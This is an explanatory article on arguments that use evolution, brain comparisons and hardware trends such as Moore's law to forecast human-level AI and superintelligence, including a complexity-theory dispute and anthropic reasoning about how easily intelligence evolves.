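# Analogies from evolution and hardware growth in arguments for machine superintelligence

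## What the arguments compare and what they try to show

Arguments from evolution and from hardware growth are attempts to work out how capable artificial intelligence (AI) can become, and how soon, by comparing it with something people already know about. One argument is that since evolution produced human minds without planning, engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce them too. Another is that a computer that does as much computing as a human brain should be able to match it. A third is that since the computing power of chips has grown at a steady rate for decades, the machine that AI needs will arrive around a particular year.

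Human-level AI here means a system that matches or exceeds people in virtually all cognitive tasks of interest, and superintelligence means a system that far exceeds the best people in virtually all cognitive tasks. The first definition includes "or exceeds" because, as Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, software already outperforms people in many fields, so a machine exactly as good as a person at everything is unlikely.

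Comparisons with brains and evolution date from the beginning of the field. The mathematician Turing (1950), asking what a computer would need to pass as a person in a typed conversation, cited estimates of the brain's storage from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits and guessed that 10⁹ would be enough for the conversation. He added that the parts of existing machines worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. Hardware therefore seemed adequate to him, and he saw programming as the difficulty. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would need fifty years to write the program. He proposed instead to build a machine with the mind of a child and teach it, trying one design after another. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's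 judgment to natural selection.

### Four conclusions

A dozen years later, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) covered much of the later debate in about two pages in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Good wrote that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He concluded that the main problem is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more, but a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than an ordinary baby. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, after which science would advance explosively. Good based a cost estimate on the ten billion neurons of the human cortex, but noted that it might be too high because electronic parts could be a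 million times faster than neurons. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

Good mixes four claims that need different kinds of evidence. The most modest is that human-level AI is possible, meaning that nothing in physics or in the nature of minds rules it out. A single living person is almost enough evidence for this claim, provided that the brain is a physical mechanism and that an artificial mechanism could do the same work.

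The claim that people can feasibly build human-level AI is much stronger than the claim that it is possible. Something can be possible yet require more money or skill than people will ever have, so evidence for feasibility has to address how much searching, computation and insight the task takes and how much of these engineers can supply. A forecast that human-level AI will arrive by some date needs still more support. The forecaster has to say how much of some resource the task requires, how much is available now and how fast the supply is growing, and has to give a reason for thinking that this resource, rather than some missing idea, is what holds AI back. Writers easily conflate these claims. Shulman and Bostrom describe the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers as arguing that human evolution shows human-level AI to be "not just possible but feasible within this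 century", a phrase that combines possibility, feasibility and a date.

The remaining claim is that machines will go well beyond people. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is its classic statement. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He therefore wrote that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". Evolution has left no example of a superintelligence, at least on Earth, so evidence for this claim has to show that human ability is well short of any ceiling and that some process could take machines past human ability. Good had considered in 1962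 whether there was a ceiling and thought it unlikely.

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) separates some of these strands by giving Good's reasoning explicit premises and supporting each one separately. The equivalence premise holds that before long there will be AI at least equal to human intelligence. The extension premise holds that AI will soon after exceed the most intelligent human, and the amplification premise that it will then reach superintelligence, which Chalmers defines as being at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. His timescales are looser, since "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades.

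Separating the claims lets a reader accept some of them without accepting all. Anyone who accepts a date for human-level AI also accepts that it is possible and feasible, but a reader can accept both of those without accepting a date. A person could also expect human-level AI within a few years while doubting that anything much smarter can exist.

### Three uses of a comparison

A comparison can do its work in three ways, and how much it proves depends heavily on which one a writer has in mind.

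An existence proof is an actual case that shows something is possible, but it doesn't show how hard that thing is to repeat. Moravec's example, which Shulman and Bostrom quote, is that birds, bats and insects "clearly demonstrated the possibility" of flight "before our culture mastered it". In 1800, a sparrow was conclusive evidence that an object heavier than air can fly, but it was little help with engineering questions such as how powerful an engine has to be or whether the wings should flap.

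An upper-bound argument goes further, because it also limits how much computation a result could require. If a process has produced a result with a certain amount of computation, and engineers could rerun that process, then the most efficient way of getting the result takes no more computation than the rerun. Karnofsky applies this reasoning to evolution in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a lay summary of a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He considers the possibility that producing very advanced AI would take about as many computations as all the animals in history have performed. He regards this as a very conservative assumption, since machine learning can make progress much faster than natural selection does. Even if human brains reason in some unique way, he argues, a rerun of the whole history of natural selection should find it again.

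The computing power actually needed may be a thousand or even a trillion times less than an upper bound. The same is true of upper bounds based on the brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, notes that it is generally easier to show that some amount of computing power is enough than to show that a machine strictly requires it, because the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way.

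Comparisons can also supply a trend to extend. The writer measures how some quantity has changed, assumes it will keep changing at a similar rate, and calculates a future value. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then research director at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, did this for the number of components on a chip and got a figure for 1975. To turn a trend into a forecast about AI, the writer also needs a target value, which usually comes from an estimate based on the brain or evolution. Most forecasts in this literature that include a date combine a trend with such an estimate.

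### Searching, training and running

Estimating how much computation evolution used means treating natural selection as a search process. Organisms vary and pass some of that variation on to their offspring. Variants that leave more offspring become more common, so new mutations arise in a population that already carries earlier successful ones. Over many generations, this process searches an enormous set of possible organisms and finds some that survive well, without foresight.

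Turing illustrated searching with the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can count up from 51, which reaches the answer, 81, on the thirty-first try, or pick numbers at random until one works. Random picking may repeat numbers, but it requires no record of earlier tries. Turing observed that evolution has to search this way, since it cannot keep track of the genetic combinations it has already tried.

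The computation needed for such a search is roughly the number of candidates multiplied by the computation needed to test each one. In nature, organisms are tested by living, which requires no computer, but an engineer evolving an intelligent program would have to run every test on one. Shulman and Bostrom say that testing typically takes the most computation, because judging a candidate plausibly means simulating a brain while it develops and learns.

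These amounts of computation are measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on real-valued numbers in a computer. FLOP measures a total, like litres, while FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures a rate, like litres per second. Notation in the literature is inconsistent. Shulman and Bostrom write FLOPS for the rate, whereas Carlsmith writes FLOPs for the plural of the total, so the two abbreviations differ only in whether the S is capitalized. FLOP/s also measures only one aspect of a computer's performance. Carlsmith stresses that a computer needs enough memory, and fast enough access to it, before its arithmetic units can do anything useful.

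Because the numbers are huge and uncertain, writers compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Turing's range for the brain's storage, 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ digits, spans five orders of magnitude, so the top figure is 100,000 times the bottom one.

The distinction between a total and a rate matters most in machine learning, where making a system and using it are separate computations. Karnofsky describes training as a massive amount of trial and error. A neural network, a program loosely modelled on connected nerve cells, starts in a random state. To teach it to tell dogs from cats, engineers show it perhaps a million labelled pictures, and after each one a procedure adjusts the network's internal connections to make the right answer more likely next time. The trained network can then classify new pictures, using little computation for each. According to Carlsmith, an image classifier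 called ResNet-152 took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train and uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image, a billion times less. A V100, a chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs some 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At full speed, one such chip would need a little over a day to train the classifier and a ten-thousandth of a second to classify an image.

Comparisons with a working brain normally yield a rate, the FLOP/s that a finished system would need in order to run. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match a human brain, given the right software. Comparisons with evolution yield a total, the FLOP that it might take to find such a system. Training compute, the FLOP used to train a model, is also a total. The research group Epoch AI puts the largest training run it knew of in mid-2026, for the language model Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. A computer running at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵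 FLOP/s would take some 16,000 years to do that much arithmetic, so hardware that could run a mind could still be far too slow to train one.

### Moore's law and doubling times

Moore's law began as an observation about manufacturing costs. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, explained that putting more components on a chip at first lowers the cost of each, because they share one piece of silicon and one package. Past a certain point the cost rises again, because too many of the more complicated chips are faulty. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had been roughly doubling every year, and Moore saw no reason for the growth to slow much for at least ten years. He therefore projected 65,000 components by 1975, after about ten doublings.

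Moore based this projection on only five data points, according to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's short history of the prediction. The projection still came true, and in 1975 he revised the future rate to a doubling every two years. The engineer Carver Mead gave Moore's law its name. The museum calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy because the industry adopted it as a target and pressed its engineers to keep up. That makes it an odd trend to extend, since it held partly through deliberate effort.

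Later writers often use "Moore's law" loosely for any steady exponential growth in computing. Price-performance, the amount of computation per unit of money, matters more to a buyer of computation, while the developer of a large AI model is concerned with the training compute it can put together. Price-performance and training compute grow at very different rates. The table compares Moore's two projections with the recent rates for AI from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026.

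| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip (Moore, 1965) | 2× | 1 year | 3.3 years |
| Components per chip (Moore, 1975) | 1.4× | 2 years | 6.6 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 5.8 years |
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | 1.4 years |

Training compute has grown faster than price-performance because developers keep spending more. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and price-performance rises 49 percent a year, which together imply about fivefold annual growth in compute, although the figures cover somewhat different periods. Spending cannot keep growing at that rate for very long, because a $100 million training run would become one costing over $27 trillion within a decade. Price-performance has no such obvious limit,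 but its growth is less smooth than a single rate suggests. Epoch AI fitted its 49 percent estimate to twelve quarters of data, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36 to 66 percent. Performance per dollar barely changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to a new generation of chips.

A simple formula converts a trend into a date. If AI requires an amount N of some resource, an amount M is available today, and the supply grows by r orders of magnitude a year, the wait in years is log₁₀(N/M) divided by r. A shortfall of six orders of magnitude takes about 35 years to close at the recent pace of price-performance, where r is 0.17, and under nine years at the pace of training compute, where r is 0.7. Because the wait depends on the logarithm of N, forecasters have been willing to name dates based on very rough biological estimates. As long as the trend continues,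 a requirement ten times larger than estimated delays the date by about six years on the slower trend and by less than a year and a half on the faster one.

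## Inferring from evolution that engineers can build intelligence

According to the evolutionary argument, engineers can probably produce human intelligence because evolution did. Its defenders want to show that this is feasible and not just possible, so they rely on facts about how evolution works, mainly that it produced intelligence without planning and with limited means.

### Clever animals and staged design

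Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, based an early version of the argument on the natural history of animals. In his account, vertebrates and molluscs descend from a very early animal with only a simple net of nerves, and each branch separately developed large brains and image-forming eyes. The octopus's brain forms a ring around its gullet, and its eye has no blind spot because the optic nerve joins the retina from behind. Yet the octopus can solve problems of the kind psychologists set for monkeys. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster inside a corked fishbowl. After a long time probing the bowl and returning to its lair, the octopus wraps three arms around the bowl and one around the cork, pulls, and eats the lobster.

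Moravec also gave examples from birds and elephants. Crows and ravens, he reported, can recognize the size of a group of up to seven without counting, while people can do so only up to three or four. Birds also do their more difficult learning with forebrain regions that mammals lack. Elephants wearing bells have stuffed them with mud before stealing bananas from plantations at night. Much of this evidence is anecdotal, and some comes from television films, so it would not support a ranking of species, but Moravec needed only the more modest claim that learning and problem solving developed several times, in brains with different layouts.

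He thought that the cleverest animals were alike in having many neurons. About a hundred neurons are enough for most animals that stay in one place, a thousand for a slug and a million for a bee, whereas imaging vision takes a billion and near-human intelligence a hundred billion. This fits his essay's main thesis that a shortage of computing power was holding AI back.

Moravec then considered how evolution could have found such brains in the time it had. The number of designs that must be tested to find the best one usually grows exponentially with the number of components, but building in stages avoids most of these tests. A device with 30 components, each of which comes in two varieties, has about a billion possible designs. A designer who can perfect three subassemblies of ten components separately needs only about 3,000 tests, plus a few to decide how the subassemblies fit together,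 though the result will probably be less efficient than the best design. Moravec argued that evolution worked in this way, going from atoms to amino acids, proteins, cells, organs and animals, and that it turned inanimate matter into a technological civilization in only two billion years.

Human culture also tries many possibilities and combines the successes. But people exchange ideas and can predict how simple trials will turn out, so culture develops new abilities orders of magnitude faster than biological evolution. Moravec wrote that because several intelligent animals arose without these advantages, their existence should give people "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order".

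He does not put a number on "in short order," though the argument depends on one. A ten-thousandfold speed-up would shrink two billion years to 200,000, and a hundred-millionfold one to twenty. Designing in stages also saves work only if someone can tell a good subassembly from a bad one before the whole is finished. Animals with simpler brains are some evidence that evolution passed through useful stages, but a program with half the parts of a mind might do nothing useful.

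### Chalmers's two premises

Chalmers reduces the argument to two premises, that evolution produced human-level intelligence and that, if it did, people can produce human-level AI before long. He concludes that, "absent defeaters", there will be such AI before long, which is his equivalence premise. A defeater is anything that stops people from using a capacity they have, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. The conclusion is therefore mainly about what people will be able to do.

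Chalmers supports the conditional premise by pointing out that evolution starts without intelligence or forethought. If such a process can produce minds, people should in principle be able to use their intelligence to do so much faster. He notes that opponents could reply that evolution had help from a superintelligent being, relied on nonmechanical processes, needed an enormous amount of luck, or followed a history too complex for people to duplicate.

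To deal with these objections, Chalmers adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. A critic who thinks evolution was extraordinarily lucky now has to reject the premise about what evolution did, and the conditional becomes easier to accept. The change makes the argument clearer but adds no evidence. The premise about evolution was originally ordinary biology. It now includes the claim that no extraordinary luck was involved, and the fact that people evolved does not establish that claim. The added words do little to answer the objection about a complex history, since a mechanical process can still be too long for anyone to repeat.

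Moravec and Chalmers disagreed about what engineers were missing. Chalmers thought in 2010 that the biggest bottleneck was software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. The argument from evolution is compatible with both views, so forecasters cannot use it to decide which resource to measure. Chalmers put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He also thought the field's long series of failed predictions called for caution, since many of them had not been obviously unreasonable at the time.

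### Two versions of the argument

Neither writer assumes that engineers will copy evolution's method. Shulman and Bostrom therefore separate two versions of the argument, one in which engineers may use any method and one in which they imitate evolution on a computer. They call the more general version the argument from problem difficulty. In slightly simplified wording, it runs:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
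2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is non-hard for evolutionary processes, then producing human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
5. Therefore, engineers will produce human-level AI before too long.

The inference from evolution is a claim about the set of all possible programs. If a search as simple as natural selection found an intelligent program, such programs cannot be too rare or too isolated, and people who search in some other way have a reasonable chance of finding one that runs on practical hardware. The inference depends heavily on whether a series of small improvements leads to an intelligent program. A search that accepts only improvements can get stuck at a program that no small change improves,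 even if better programs exist.

In Shulman and Bostrom's non-hard scenario, a smooth path of improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life also develop human-level intelligence. In their contrasting scenario, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life develops it. Shulman and Bostrom therefore address luck in a separate premise, that intelligence is non-hard to evolve, whereas Chalmers included it in his premise about evolution. Human existence is hard to use as evidence for the separate premise, because the inhabitants of even the luckiest planet would find that intelligence had evolved there.

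The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps the premises about evolution but drops those about the skill of engineers. It relies on genetic algorithms, programs that maintain a population of candidate solutions, score each one and produce the next generation from altered copies of the best. It also assumes that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much selection as took place in our evolutionary past. Running genetic algorithms on those computers should then produce systems with human-level intelligence.

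In this version, engineers rerun evolution on computers, which requires no theory of intelligence but an enormous amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even another century of Moore's law would not supply enough for a straightforward rerun. The argument then depends on how much computation a more efficient search could save. They cannot estimate this, so they rely instead on the argument from problem difficulty.

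Modern machine learning fits neither version neatly. The essay *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* helps explain this by distinguishing an outer algorithm from the inner algorithm that it edits. In human evolution, the outer algorithm was natural selection and the inner one was the brain's way of processing information. When a computer learns to play Pac-Man, the outer algorithm is a learning procedure and the inner one is the program that chooses the moves. As in the evolutionary version, a computer does the searching. But the learning procedure typically uses gradient descent, which calculates small changes that will improve the program, whereas natural selection depends on helpful mutations occurring. The amount of computation needed to repeat evolution is therefore a poor guide to how much machine learning needs.

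### What engineers have and what evolution had

The weakest point of the argument from problem difficulty is the step from "non-hard for evolution" to "not extremely difficult for engineers". Evolution's record alone can't justify this step, which also depends on how engineers compare with evolution. The comparison doesn't always favour engineers. Evolution has produced countless animals that feed, heal and reproduce in the wild, and Shulman and Bostrom mention the technical difficulty of building robots that could do the same.

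They conclude that anyone who uses the argument must add some optimism about human problem solving, or about AI researchers in particular, and must support it with independent evidence. Otherwise, the argument assumes much of what it is meant to prove. But with too much optimism, the appeal to evolution becomes unnecessary, because someone who expects researchers to solve even problems that are extremely difficult for blind evolution already has a reason to expect human-level AI.

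The argument is therefore most useful to people with intermediate views. A reader might think that engineers usually do at least as well as evolution on design problems, but suspect that intelligence may be too difficult to produce without extraordinary luck. Learning that intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce would remove that suspicion. It would be much less persuasive to a reader who doubts that engineers can match evolution at building minds.

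Differences between evolution and engineering as kinds of search give some support to intermediate optimism. Engineers can select for reasoning alone, whereas natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring. The disadvantages of intelligence often outweigh its benefits to an animal, since a better brain may use more energy or take longer to mature, and in a dangerous environment the animal may die before it benefits from what it has learned. Shulman and Bostrom add that much of natural selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as defences in the continuing contest between immune systems and parasites.

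Engineers also have foresight. Natural selection can get stuck on a design that every small change makes worse, even if a much better design is only a few changes away. An engineer can notice the problem and get around it, for example by setting a graded series of intelligence tests. Deadly mutations keep recurring in nature, but an engineer can avoid repeating such changes and use the effect of one change to predict the effects of similar ones.

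Engineers can save further work by using existing technology. Computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to reinvent the molecules that supply cells with energy, which may have taken a large share of all the selection on Earth. They can also study the human brain, whereas evolution had no existing brain to copy. Chalmers's other argument for AI is that people will eventually be able to emulate the brain, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour.

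On the other hand, evolution had vast amounts of time and enormous numbers of trials. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ creatures have existed on Earth, and huge numbers of them were undergoing selection at any moment. Evolution also took place in a real physical world, whereas an engineer who evolves programs has to simulate an environment for them, and a very detailed one would require far more computation than a simple one. Robots in the real world would avoid the simulation but could not run faster than real time, so repeating important evolutionary developments might take millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that so much realism is necessary. They find it plausible that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would work better than a copy of nature.

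Engineers' advantages mostly reduce the number of trials they need, while evolution's advantages allowed it to run more trials. Listing these differences makes it more believable that engineers can build intelligence because evolution produced it, but it doesn't show which side's advantages are larger for intelligence in particular.

### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

The evolutionary argument assumes that a search with realistic resources can find an intelligent program. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) challenges this assumption with a claimed proof that learning to behave like a human from data is intractable.

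A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. For an intractable problem, even moderately large inputs can require astronomical resources. The theorem states that learning human-like behaviour is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve tractably. Nearly all specialists believe that no tractable method exists for these problems, though nobody has proved it.

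Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw examples from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation with a behaviour that people might display in it, and n is the number of binary digits that describe the situation. Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. If B is the set of all behaviours and B_s contains those that people might display in situation s, then the program A must satisfy

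Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

where ε(n) is the margin over chance. The margin can be very small as long as it doesn't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If the margin is 1/n², for example, a program facing situations of 1,000 digits has to beat chance by only one in a million. Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program on every attempt either. A small probability of success is enough, provided that it meets the same condition.

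The other conditions also make the task easier. Ingenia's data contain no errors or bias, Ingenia can use any present or future method, and a suitable program definitely exists. Because the task is intractable even under these conditions, van Rooij and colleagues infer that the messier task real engineers face must be at least as hard.

The proof is by contradiction and uses a 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara about a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Its examples are strings of n binary digits, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short and efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss. Hirahara proved that determining which is true is intractable. Suppose that Ingenia has a tractable learning method. Ingenia could run it many times on the labelled strings and test each resulting program on new examples. If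 the best program clearly beat a coin toss, a perfect program would have to exist, and if none did, there would very probably be no perfect program. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance tractably, so the learning method cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call such systems "decoys" and expect rigorous tests to show large differences from human behaviour, however impressive the systems look.

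### The reply, and the fact that brains evolved

The theorem does not establish this conclusion, because the meaning of D changes. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) points out that the problem description defines D as the distribution of human behaviour, while the proof lets D be any distribution that a computer can efficiently sample. The appendix requires a method that learns "regardless of the distribution", which is far more than human-level AI needs. Computer scientists already knew that some tractable functions are impossible to learn tractably from examples.

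Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing "human behaviour" with the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same and appears to prove that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have done it successfully since 2012. By the same reasoning, even learning whether a picture is dark or light on average would be intractable.

The underlying mistake is to assume that one problem is as hard as the whole family it belongs to. Guerzhoy compares it to a standard problem in logic, deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. This problem is NP-complete in general but easy when every clause contains only two terms. Human behaviour is also highly structured, and a learning method can have an inductive bias (a built-in preference for certain patterns) that suits this structure.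 For example, convolutional networks probably learn easily from photographs because their design suits natural images.

Guerzhoy also considers ways to repair the proof. Van Rooij has stressed that D is not completely arbitrary, since a computer must be able to sample from it efficiently, but this restriction still allows strings of gibberish that people would hardly ever produce. Another possible repair assumes that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results cannot be learned from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. They can do more with pen and paper, but the written steps might then be part of the data and make learning easier. If the data leave out a secret encryption key, no learner can predict the encrypted message, but that is little evidence about whether human intelligence is learnable.

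Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that machine learning can produce human-level AI, and accepts that people may never find a suitable inductive bias. The theorem is still a good answer to anyone who thinks engineers must succeed because an intelligent program exists, but it does not estimate how hard that program is to find.

The disagreement has continued since Guerzhoy's objection. In their 2026 article *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest repeat the theorem as an established result and write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces human-level AI. The main text doesn't discuss the change in the meaning of D.

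Human brains are a further difficulty for the strong reading of the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that human thinking is a form of computation, and grant that a program with human-like behaviour exists, but the main text of their 2024 paper does not explain how evolution found one. Natural selection preserved whatever reproduced and never had to match examples of human behaviour, so van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution faced a different problem. But engineers who want a machine that is good at cognitive tasks don't have to match human behaviour either.

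Children are harder to dismiss as evidence, because a child learns to behave like other people within about twenty years, from limited examples and with the help of an inherited brain. In the theorem's terms, the inherited brain is an inductive bias, and Ingenia may use any method, including one with the same bias. At least one kind of learner can therefore learn human behaviour.

Someone who accepts this can still argue that evolution found the right bias only through astronomical luck, which engineers cannot count on. The theorem does not support that claim, which is about natural history and contradicts Shulman and Bostrom's premise that human intelligence was non-hard for evolution to produce.

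## Whether our own existence shows that intelligence evolves easily

Both versions of the evolutionary argument assume that because evolution produced human intelligence, it was not hard for evolution to do so. Human existence is weaker evidence for this assumption than it seems, because only inhabitants of planets where intelligence evolved can consider the question. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only certain outcomes produce observers.

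Shulman and Bostrom call their two scenarios Non-hard Intelligence, in which most planets with life develop human-level intelligence, and Hard Intelligence, in which only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both scenarios, all observers would find, as we do, that intelligence evolved on their planet, because a planet where it never evolved has no observers.

This objection applies only to inferring how often evolution succeeds from a single success that we were bound to see. It doesn't affect the other premises. People did evolve, and engineers may still be good at solving problems that blind evolution solved easily. But if Hard Intelligence is true, the argument from problem difficulty no longer gives a reason to think that intelligent programs are easy to find. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is even weaker, because engineers would have to simulate evolution on vast numbers of planets to get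 one success.

The luck could have come at many points, including the origin of life, the first complex cells, the first nervous systems or even the layout of the Solar System. It could also have come during the evolution of the brain. The forum post *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes a hypothetical brain with an easy module, which natural selection can improve, and a hard module, which contains most of the complexity. At first a crude substitute does the hard module's job in a narrow range of cases. Then the real module appears by sheer luck, and selection continues from there. Engineers would have to find the hard module without that luck.

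However, the selection effect can hide how unlikely intelligence is only if the universe is large enough that intelligence was likely to evolve somewhere. The observable universe contains about 10²² stars. Even if every one of them had a planet with life, under Hard Intelligence we would expect only 10⁻⁹⁷⁸ civilizations among them, so the scenario is believable only if the whole universe is vastly larger. Some cosmological theories describe an infinite universe. The premise would also fail if intelligence were far less rare than that. If it developed on one living planet in 10¹⁵, the same 10²² planets would have ten million civilizations, yet rerunning evolution on a computer until it succeeded would be hopeless.

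### God's Coin Toss

Philosophers disagree about how to reason when the evidence includes one's own existence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of the actual observers in your reference class, which might be all humans or all intelligent beings. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers like you exist.

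A thought experiment called God's Coin Toss shows how the rules differ. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room and knows the set-up. You discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under SSA, with everyone God creates in the reference class, the probability of heads is 1/2 before you see your room number. Heads would put you in the first ten rooms for certain, while tails would give you only a 10 in 1,000 chance of being there. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, then gives

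P(heads) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 100/101

Under SIA, you first multiply the probability of each outcome by the number of people it would create. The odds of heads to tails become 10 to 1,000, so the probability of heads is only 1/101 before you see the number. The room number then counts in favour of heads exactly as it did under SSA:

P(heads) = (10 × 1) / (10 × 1 + 1,000 × 1/100) = 10/20 = 1/2

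SIA users can also get this answer more directly, by noting that ten people occupy the first ten rooms whichever way the coin lands.

The rules differ on whether your existence is itself evidence about the coin. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, clarifies this by replacing God with an experimenter. In one version, the experimenter draws ten or a thousand subjects at random from a very large pool. Being chosen is evidence for tails, and the final probability of heads is 1/2. In the other, the experimenter guarantees you a place whichever way the coin lands, so taking part isn't evidence either way, and the final probability of heads is 100/101.

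Olum thinks these answers are uncontroversial and that God's Coin Toss resembles the random draw. Everyone God creates can reason in the same way, but the experimenter can guarantee places to at most ten people, because heads leaves room for only ten. This argument treats people who might have existed like people waiting in a pool, and opponents of SIA reject that step.

### Applying the rules to evolution

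Suppose the reference class for SSA is all evolved beings with human-level intelligence. In both of Shulman and Bostrom's scenarios, every member of this class lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. Observing that intelligence evolved on our planet is therefore equally probable in both, so someone who starts undecided between the scenarios should remain undecided.

SIA favours a hypothesis in proportion to the number of civilizations like ours it predicts. With the same number of living planets, Non-hard Intelligence produces about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many such civilizations, so someone who started out undecided should consider it about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as Hard Intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom observe that even if biological evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, a user of SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence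 is not hard to evolve.

The neutral result under SSA depends on the reference class. In Olum's example, a coin landing heads creates ten humans, and tails creates the same ten humans plus 990 chimpanzees. A human should be almost certain of heads if chimpanzees belong to the reference class, but should assign it a probability of 1/2 if they don't. Similarly, in the question about evolution, if the class includes all animals, then under Hard Intelligence almost every member lives on a planet without human-level intelligence. Finding yourself to be human would be about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely than under Non-hard Intelligence, so SSA would support easy evolution about as strongly as SIA does. SIA avoids this problem because a larger reference class increases the number of observers and reduces your share of them by the same factor.

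Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue that the reference-class problem is only apparent. They multiply the probability that someone with exactly your memories exists by the probability of selecting that person from all observers. The first factor grows with the number of observers and the second shrinks, so the two effects cancel. What remains is proportional to the probability that anyone exists at all:

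1 − (1 − θφ)ᴺ

Here N is the number of places where life could arise, θ is the probability that it arises at a given one, and φ is the probability that conscious observers then evolve there. Our existence is evidence only against values of θφ far below 1/N, because at those values there would probably be no observers anywhere.

This agrees with the neutral result under SSA, but Brewer and colleagues obtain it with conscious observers as the reference class. If the class also includes simpler animals that don't count as observers, their method gives a result roughly proportional to φ, which strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily. They advise using a class at least as large as the group the question concerns. That advice seems to point to the wider class when the question is how often life leads to intelligence, so the choice of class still affects the conclusion.

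### An old planet and an empty sky

The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours hypotheses on which more observers have evidence like ours, which doesn't mean those on which intelligence evolves most easily. We evolved about 4.5 billion years after our planet formed. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, there would be more civilizations but fewer that appeared so late. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that this favours an intermediate difficulty, with intelligence typically taking several billion years to evolve and arising fairly reliably on planets with life.

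We also see no sign of other civilizations. If they were very common and could travel between galaxies, one would probably have arrived here before humans evolved. The essay *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* illustrates how this absence limits SIA by comparing three hypotheses about the observable universe. In the table, each hypothesis's SIA weight is its number of civilizations relative to the number in the rarest case.

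| One civilization per | Expected civilizations | SIA weight | Chance of seeing nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ stars | 10¹² | 10²⁰ | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10²⁰ stars | 100 | 10¹⁰ | not very small |
| 10³⁰ stars | 10⁻⁸ | 1 | nearly certain |

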